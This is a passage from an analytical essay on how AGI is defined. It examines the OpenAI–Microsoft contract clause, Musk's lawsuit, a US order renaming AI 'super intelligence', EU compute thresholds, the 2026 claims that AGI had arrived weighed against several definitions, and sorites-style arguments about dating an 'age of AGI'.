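| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
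| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | the announcement does not mention them |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verified AGI, though spread over a longer period | through 2030, up to a cap |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | through any cloud provider |

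With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer bring the date forward on its own, but it could still delay it, because the panel's task was to verify OpenAI's declaration. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or which definition they would use. Both matter because experts who agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have verified AGI immediately, while those who agreed with Chollet might not have done so for years.

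Large sums depended on the definition. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue. With an illustrative revenue of $50 billion a year, each year without a verified AGI would have cost OpenAI another $10 billion. The definition mattered less over time for Microsoft's rights to the research methods, because those rights had a 2030 limit. Verification would have ended them four years early at the start of 2027, but only one year early at the start of 2030.

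In February 2026, a joint statement on Microsoft's blog still described the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it as unchanged. The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

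OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September 2026 at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing by welcoming the journalists to "the AGI era". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's welcome could have raised the question of whether OpenAI was asking the panel to meet. By September 2026, OpenAI could use the term however it liked without affecting Microsoft's rights.

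### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to use the same clause in a lawsuit he filed against the company on 29 February 2024. His lawyers wrote that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm", as WIRED reported in *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for ‘Flagrant Breaches’ of Contract*. They asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

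The argument works only if the threshold for AGI is low. Freethink pointed out that Google DeepMind's scale classed the leading language models of the time as "Emerging" AGI. If a court had accepted that level, Microsoft could have lost its right to GPT-4. Under the charter's definition, the court would almost certainly have ruled the other way, because GPT-4 could not outperform people at most paid work. A judge would also normally interpret the licence according to what the parties meant, and Musk was not a party to it.

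The lawsuit also put OpenAI in an awkward position, because a high threshold suited it better in court even though a low one would have given it more leverage over Microsoft. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024).

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. He asked the court to make OpenAI publish the research behind GPT-4. Publication would also have helped his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2024). By the trial in 2026, the main issue was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and the removal of Sam Altman as chief executive.

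On 18 May 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The verdict concerned only the three-year time limit, so it did not settle whether GPT-4 was an AGI. Musk said he would appeal. According to iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit*, the judge warned that an appeal might be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

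### An order to say "super intelligence"

US law defines artificial intelligence without setting a minimum level of ability. Under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter probably qualifies, since it decides which emails to hide and people set its objective.

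On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated reason, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order gives the term the existing statutory meaning of AI, so agencies may now have to use it even for simple tools such as spam filters, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

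The executive order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order changes no statutes, earlier regulations or contracts, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Another law firm, Wiley, warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that problems may arise if federal language comes to differ from the terms in state laws and international standards.

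The order could matter more if Congress changed the legal definition of AI. According to Arnold & Porter, the president's science adviser had 60 days to send him a draft definition of super intelligence that Congress could enact. The adviser also had to judge whether the new definition should replace the existing one for AI or only adjust it, and to suggest matching changes to other laws. Suppose a law required agencies to test any AI for errors before using it. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with "super intelligence", defined as a system that outperforms the best human experts, agencies would no longer have to test a simple program that ranks benefit claims, even though it would be just as likely to make mistakes as before.

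The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and no draft seems to have appeared by the deadline. In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

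### The EU's compute thresholds

One part of the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft relied on a measurable quantity: compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training compute as a stand-in for ability and measures it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

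| Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| more than 10²³ operations | Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy on copyright. |
| more than 10²⁵ operations | The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. |

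Developers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate for the version with 8 billion parameters is about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is above only the lower threshold. The estimate for the version with 405 billion parameters is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above both.

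As a measure of danger, the exact threshold of 10²⁵ operations is arbitrary. Models trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ and 10.1 × 10²⁴ operations differ by about 2% in compute and probably hardly at all in ability, but the presumption covers only the larger one. The threshold is still workable because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's records. They don't have to agree on what intelligence is or wait for benchmark results.

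The Act also provides ways to correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users, and can change the threshold as the technology develops. Before 2025, the AGI clause had no such corrections, and OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had been reached.

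Compute remains an imperfect guide to ability, and developers can work around a threshold based on it. Better data and training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold and let the model reason for longer when people use it.

Compute alone cannot show that a model is general, so regulators still have to judge which tasks a model can do, even with a numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations. It is well above the lower threshold but does not count as general-purpose because it does only one narrow kind of task.

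## Which definitions did the systems of 2026 meet?

Few of the people who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived said which definition they were using. The definition determines what counts as evidence. If an AGI must do everything people can do, a single ordinary task that a system cannot do disqualifies it. If an AGI only has to do most tasks, one failure proves little, and both those who say AGI has arrived and those who deny it need results from a large and varied sample of tasks.

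### The first claims of the year

Around the new year, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra, who reports the claim in Planned Obsolescence, replied that Opus 4.5 could not run a profitable vending machine. That is evidence that it did not meet a definition covering virtually all cognitive tasks, but weak evidence that it did not meet OpenAI's, which requires only most economically valuable work. Her stronger argument is that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly. She thinks this explains why they beat experts at one-off tasks but did badly at long, open-ended projects, which make up a lot of valuable work. The Remote Labor Index supports her argument, since the best agents were completing only about 4% of its freelance projects in February.

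Later that month, *AGI is Here* (Worley, 2026) made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, released just over two weeks earlier. Worley wrote that in 2018 he would have expected an AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals and meaningfully attempt most tasks that people can do. He thought only the range of tasks was debatable, since neither model could make a peanut butter sandwich, and he attributed that more to the harness than to the model.

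Worley's standard is close to the argument for calling GPT-4 a weak AGI, because a system can "meaningfully attempt" a task without succeeding at it. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI". His claim is reasonable by that standard, but he gives little support for the date. He says that earlier models were worse on all four counts but doesn't say how good a model has to be. One reader complained that he gave no examples, and another pointed out that he mostly used the models for programming, where they are strongest. Worley answered that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument. He hoped the claim would wake people up to the dangers of AI, which is not a commercial motive but still gave him a reason to choose a dramatic title.

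Todd rejected such claims by listing tasks at which the models of early 2026 were still worse than almost all people. They could not manage anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, coped badly with scammers, misjudged how confident they should be, and could not beat children at Pokémon.

Some of this list went out of date within months. By September, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-6 Astra often navigated web pages at superhuman speed. But Todd also has a practical reason for keeping the threshold at the human level. An AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive. One that can do almost everything people can do could work independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy. Worley's minimum viable AGI could be only a tool in this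 sense.

### The case in *Nature*

The most careful argument that AGI had arrived was a comment by four academics in *Nature* in February. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It argues that a machine does not have to be perfect or universal to qualify, because people do not require that of one another. No person masters every field, and people misremember and reason badly.

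Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study at their university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The next level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models had reached the lower two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

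This is good evidence that the models matched educated people at many tasks, but it does not show that they could do almost all cognitive tasks, as the definition requires. Mitchell's objection about the bar exam applies here too, because a model that wins an olympiad medal may lack the other abilities of a person who wins one.

Several philosophers made related objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve a body. Will Conner thought that a general intelligence might have to form new goals and pursue them as circumstances change. Chen and colleagues admit that current models rarely act unless someone asks them to, but reply that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. That is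 true, but such an oracle could not run a project from start to finish, which is one of the cognitive tasks that people do.

Their answer about learning has a similar weakness. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The comparison works for chess because the skill is complete once the master has it, but it works less well for a job whose tasks keep changing, where the slower learner would always be behind.

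Chen and colleagues, who are academics, accuse industry leaders of judging AGI by profitability instead of intelligence. One of their critics, Marcus, has a long public record of scepticism to defend. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that high benchmark scores do not show general intelligence, because benchmarks test separate skills under controlled conditions and developers increasingly train models on similar questions.

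They also argue that identical behaviour can have different causes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the pigeons could then do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

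The news experiment is useful evidence, but it supports better tests more than it supports looking inside the machine. Overconfidence is behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would reveal it. In a purer version of the objection on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough table of stored replies could answer any typed question, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would be impossibly large, so in practice it is more useful to test whether a model can handle cases it has not stored.

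The history of the term does not support the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that people have weakened the original meaning of AGI, for instance by redefining it as the ability to do economically useful work. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work, and Legg and Hutter, whom their reply cites for the traditional meaning, measure intelligence only by the rewards an agent earns.

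The reply plays down AI proofs of Erdős problems, partly because some of them had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That reason does not apply to the two problems that Astra solved in September, which Bloom had picked partly for their difficulty. The reply's criticism that models depended on people to set their tasks and correct their work has held up better.

### What Brockman claimed

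Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra on 3 September combine three statements that need different evidence:

- Astra is AGI. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.
- We are in an AGI era. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying that it is "not unreasonable" to feel this. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not, as he once expected, in one big moment.
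- People may later date AGI to about now. Brockman thought that they would look back and choose roughly this time, and perhaps this model.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra only "proto-AGI" but thinks it might have started an AGI era. He compares it to the first smartphone, which started the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones. Tests of Astra can settle only whether the model is AGI, not whether it started an era, because an era may begin with a product that lacks most of what later defines it.

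The prediction about future opinion could come true even if Astra fails every definition now in use. Historians might choose 2026 because Astra helped build a later system that did qualify. They might instead choose GPT-4 and 2023, even if Astra met a strict definition.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that Brockman gave no particular definition, test or threshold. He did describe a criterion in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He considers the real question to be whether a system can learn, including from the person using it, and adapt to that person's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its network or by writing notes to itself. But he set no level for this ability, and said that "maybe" the previous model, Astra or the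 next one would cross most people's threshold, which suggests that he had not measured Astra against a threshold of his own.

There is some evidence that Astra meets his criterion within a single session, since it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people typically need. There is much less evidence that it adapts to a user over months. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the written instructions that OpenAI's staff had used to teach earlier models how to work at the company made Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra generalises better. It suggests that Astra needs less guidance, but it doesn't show that Astra learns from the people who guide it.

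Brockman put more emphasis on computer use when speaking to reporters, meaning Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. This greatly widens the range of tasks a model can attempt, because most programs give an AI no other way to control all their functions, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks across different applications, according to OpenAI figures reported by Live Science.

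OpenAI has a commercial reason to talk about AGI, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet shortly before the launch, its chief executive, Altman, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would not matter. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Altman gave no definition either, so no test could confirm or refute his claim that AGI is "sort of" here.

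Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to avoid judging whether a system is AGI without specifying a definition, but a system can still be judged against each definition separately.

### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's qualifications. He congratulated OpenAI on Astra and promised another 400,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra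 and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He was right about the post, which contains no argument that a disinterested reader could check, although Nvidia's financial interest does not make Huang's claim false.

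Huang had made the same claim in March, six months before Astra, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and he was a little more specific then. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. That is a demanding task, but it is only one task, and he said only that an AI could do it, not that one had. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Most people use "narrow AI" to mean an AI that has reached the human level only for certain tasks.

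Forrester's own claim that AGI had arrived was easier to check, because the consultancy had published its criteria a year earlier. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Astra wrote its own programming libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3's games, which Forrester counts as building tools. Astra also learned during the games, but Forrester concedes that this learning "dies with the run". Forrester calls collaboration the weakest of the three abilities and says Astra only just meets the threshold for two of them.

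Forrester can still announce AGI because it divides AGI into stages, and the first stage requires much less than its definition. A first-stage system only has to act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, whereas the definition requires it to act "autonomously" and "across domains". A system that meets only the first stage's requirements therefore doesn't meet the definition, and Forrester's name for that stage, "barely competent AGI", is generous. Forrester also sells reports and advisory sessions about what companies should do next, so it benefits if its clients believe that a new stage has begun.

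In November, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by Ethan Mollick, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs, in which computer work is only one part. Even so, Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it still fell well short of people in important parts of many tasks.

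Mollick's examples are impressive. Given one request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard without public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. These are single attempts chosen by one user with early access to the model, so they show what it can do but not how often. Planning a business is also different from making it profitable, as Cotra pointed out about the vending machine.

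On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century conjecture about where a certain mathematical function equals zero. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared two days later that superintelligence, a higher threshold than AGI, had arrived, but he did not name a model or offer specific evidence. Musk has invested heavily in AI, although here he was praising a competitor's system.

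The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader making the familiar objection that the teenager had also had 17 years of training. Driving is irrelevant to definitions that leave out physical work, but LeCun's underlying point stands, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extraordinary achievement in one field, and superintelligence usually means exceeding people in nearly all fields.

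### The verdicts

In this table, "not met" means there is good evidence that current systems fall short. "Not measured" means nobody has published the test that would decide the matter, so a system might pass or fail.

| Definition | Best evidence by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, as in the weak-AGI argument: one system attempts almost any short task and does many as well as an educated person | GPT-4 passed the bar exam and most of the Polish medical exams, and later models are much stronger | Met |
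| Competent AGI: at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Models match professionals on many short tasks, but nobody has tested a representative range | Not measured |
| Ten-domain score of 100% | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and the project has published no score for a newer model | Not measured for the systems of 2026 |
| Most economically valuable work, at no more than an expert's cost | The best agent completes about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index | Not met |
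| Learning anything people can learn, at least as efficiently | Astra needed fewer moves than people in the small games of ARC-AGI-3 | Not measured across the full range |
| Self-sufficiency: AI systems could maintain and copy themselves without people | People still do essential work in mines, chip factories and power plants | Not met |

The definition based on breadth is the easiest to judge. Anyone who accepts it should date AGI to GPT-4 or earlier, so Astra's release did not change whether it was met.

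The ten-domain score has no up-to-date result, so the table lists it as "not measured", but a perfect score looks very unlikely. A score of 100 requires full marks in every domain, including the 4 points for avoiding false statements. OpenAI's internal tests found a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, but Live Science reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis found 51% in its own test. The two tests evidently measure different things, and Astra might lose some of those points even at the lower rate. Todd expected newer models with good harnesses to improve on GPT-5, especially at memory, but he too doubted that they would reach full marks.

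There is direct evidence that the systems of 2026 did not meet the definitions based on economically valuable work. Scores were below half on all three benchmarks, even before counting the cost of checking the work: 21% on the Remote Labor Index, 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, and 45.9% for the best system on *Agents' Last Exam*. These figures may understate what AI can do in ordinary work because developers choose difficult tasks for their benchmarks, but they also leave out nearly all physical work.

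Price further weakens the case for calling Astra the first AGI, because Astra did not offer better value for office work than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol on a set of general tests. Astra also ranked lower than Sol had on a version of GDPval.

Whether the systems of 2026 met definitions based on learning efficiency depends on what is counted. If training data counts, they clearly did not. If only the practice needed for a new task counts, Astra did much better, but only in small games. For learning that lasts for months, nobody has published a comparison between the models of late 2026 and new employees in the same job.

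The systems of 2026 were not self-sufficient. No benchmark was needed to establish this, because AI systems had no robots that could keep the power grid, mines and chip factories running without people. In January, Cotra thought that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities as well. A brilliant proof in November did not show otherwise, because producing it did not require the AI to maintain its own power supply.

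Competent AGI is the most borderline case. Google DeepMind's 2025 update of its grading paper still placed the best models at Emerging, according to Todd, and much stronger models have come out since. GDPval results suggest that the newer models match experienced professionals on many well-specified office tasks. But models do not improve at every task at once. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

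A fair test would need a published list of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and a sample of people with the skill each task requires. Morris and colleagues have not specified what share of the tasks counts as "most", so even complete test results might not show whether a system meets the definition.

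## Is every starting date for an "age of AGI" arbitrary?

Suppose researchers had tested every AI system of the past ten years on every cognitive task, and everyone accepted the results. They could still disagree about when the age of AGI began. The argument that any date would be arbitrary has three parts:

1. Capability grows by degrees, so two neighbouring systems never differ enough to justify calling only one of them an AGI.
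2. Capability has many dimensions, and nothing forces people to weight them in one way rather than another.
3. Whether a system passes depends on the tasks and the budget, which somebody has to choose.

All three points are true, but they rule out an exact date rather than a justified range of dates.

### Small steps

The argument from small steps is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. The same reasoning in reverse, starting with a million grains and removing one at a time, "proves" that a single grain is a heap.

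Training a language model involves making a very large number of small adjustments to its internal numbers. The untrained network is not an AGI, and it seems no single adjustment could turn a system that isn't an AGI into one. By this reasoning, no amount of training could produce an AGI.

Product releases hide these small steps. GPT-4 looked like a leap from GPT-3.5 partly because the public saw only finished models. A release date is exact, but it partly depends on when a company chose to stop training the model and start selling it.

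Most philosophers think the paradox contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

- **The epistemic theory** holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. One particular adjustment would produce the first AGI, but we could never know which. This preserves ordinary logic, though even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe.
- **Supervaluationism** considers every reasonable way of making the word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Some adjustment produced the first AGI" can then be true even though no particular adjustment is the first on every version.
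- **Degree theories** allow a sentence to be partly true. Suppose "this system is an AGI" goes from completely false to completely true in 1,000 equal steps. On a standard calculation, each claim that "if this system isn't an AGI, the next one isn't either" is 99.9% true, but 1,000 tiny errors add up to a false conclusion. Critics ask where the numbers come from.
- **Contextualism** holds that the boundary moves with the situation. People who compare two neighbouring systems will put both on the same side, so they never find the line between them.

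All four accounts allow for clear cases. Deep Blue was not an AGI, and a system that beat every expert at every cognitive task would be one. Anyone who rejects the term AGI because of the sorites paradox would also have to reject "child", "bald" and "day".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that better information could settle from those that no inquiry could settle. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, but no investigation will reveal the minimum number of grains in a heap. AGI has borderline cases of both kinds. Tests could show whether a system matches the median skilled adult on 85% of cognitive tasks, but not whether 85% is enough for Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks is required.

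Vagueness is also different from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean a young person or someone's offspring of any age, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which they mean. Many arguments about AGI are ambiguous in this way, and the speakers could resolve them by stating their definitions, though "most" and "nearly all" would still be vague.

A range of dates has vague edges too, just as it is as unclear when twilight begins as when it gives way to night. Someone who says that AGI arrived "between 2023 and 2030" avoids naming a day, but those two years are not exact boundaries either.

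### Many dimensions

Piles of wheat can be ranked by their number of grains. Colours are harder to rank, because two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and there may be no answer to which is redder. AI systems are hard to rank for a similar reason. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better than its predecessor at unfamiliar games but worse at customer support.

In an invented example, a developer releases one system a year and scores it from 0 to 10 for reasoning and for memory. A weighted average of at least 6 counts as AGI, so the year a system first qualifies can depend on the weight given to each score.

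| Year | Reasoning | Memory | Average, 80% reasoning | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | **6.8** | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | **6.5** | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 9.4 | 8.5 | **7.6** |

AGI arrives in year 3, 4 or 5, depending on the weights. But no weighting can put it before year 2, when the stronger ability first reaches 6, or after year 5, when the weaker one does. So however much people disagree about the weights, they must agree that the year 1 system is not an AGI and that the year 5 system is.

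The example assumes that everyone accepts the same two scales and the same threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the disagreement is more basic. It treats performance levels, ability profiles and learning efficiency as three different quantities, so more evidence about the systems need not lead to agreement on whether they are AGI.

He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in politics and art. Competent speakers keep disputing these concepts because the words for them both describe and evaluate. Calling a system intelligent partly means saying that its abilities are the ones that matter. This explains why people dispute the weights, but it doesn't make every choice equally good. A hospital choosing a system to follow patients for years has a strong reason to give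 memory a high weight.

### Tasks and budgets

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to turn the dependence on tasks and budgets into a mathematical result. The paper writes the claim that a system is an AGI as

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Majumdar argues that the statement "A is an AGI", where A is a system, is undefined rather than false unless four things are specified: the set of tasks 𝒯; the task distribution μ, which gives the probability that a test will draw each task; the performance measure Π; and the budget B for computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

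The definition has nine requirements. One is breadth, which means the system must reach a set level of performance on a randomly chosen task with at least a set probability. The system must also learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, withstand small changes, pursue general goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints.

The first theorem shows that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and fail under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes a test made up of only the first task and fails one made up of only the second. This shows that somebody has to choose the tasks, but it doesn't show that the verdict would vary much among sensible choices, because nobody proposes to test general intelligence with a single task.

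In a second theorem, on fragility, the paper claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can make an AGI stop qualifying, provided it fails some task. But the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. Replacing 1% of the tasks with ones it fails raises its failure rate to at most 3%, so it still passes. Disqualifying it would require replacing more than 3% of the tasks. An arbitrarily small change can therefore disqualify only a system that barely passes.

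The paper also concludes that no system can count as an AGI under every task distribution. But its theorem for a finite list of tasks shows only that a system's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. A system that did well on every listed task would therefore do well under every distribution, just as the year-5 system passed under every weighting. Majumdar rejects this worst-case standard because adding a single impossible task to the list would disqualify every system.

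Finally, the paper argues that no program can correctly determine from every system's description whether that system is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. It assumes that systems have finite descriptions, that AGI depends only on behaviour, and that some systems qualify and others don't. But Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, including those that may run forever. If the tasks are finite in number and have time limits, an examiner can in principle run the system on all of them.

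Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's arrival a "category error" unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them. This criticism is fair for forecasts that don't define "AGI", but it mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus questions, which specify the tests, the pass marks and some of the limits on practice.

### Arbitrary lines and conventional ones

Many countries treat people as adults from their 18th birthday. The exact day is a convention, since no legislator could show that people mature then and not a month later. But there is good reason to set it somewhere between the ages of eight and 30, because nearly all eight-year-olds lack the judgement to sign a contract and nearly all 30-year-olds have it. Courts also need a single line that everybody can check. The EU's compute threshold for AI models has the same kind of justification.

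A line is arbitrary in the stronger sense when no such reasons support it. For example, dating the age of AGI to the first model with a 5 in its name would give an exact date, but nobody would have a reason to care about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the example of "child". A speaker cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, but can adopt that meaning for a special purpose. People then judge the new meaning by whether it is simple, useful and consistent with clear cases in ordinary usage, not by whether it is true.

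GPT-4's release does fairly well as a starting date on these criteria. It was a single public event and marks roughly when one system could pass many professional exams without separate training for each. It is less useful to a labour ministry, because most jobs require more than passing exams. A date based on AI replacing workers would suit the ministry better but be much harder to observe. Different purposes can justify different dates, just as a country can reasonably set one minimum age for driving and another for buying alcohol.

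Some starting dates are wrong for any purpose. After the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 an AGI, the blogger Milan published a correspondence about AGI. One reader replied sarcastically that perhaps Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the 1830s and never completed, had been AGI too. The Engine is one of the clearest cases of a machine that is not an AGI, so the age of AGI did not begin with it.

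### How historians date the Industrial Revolution

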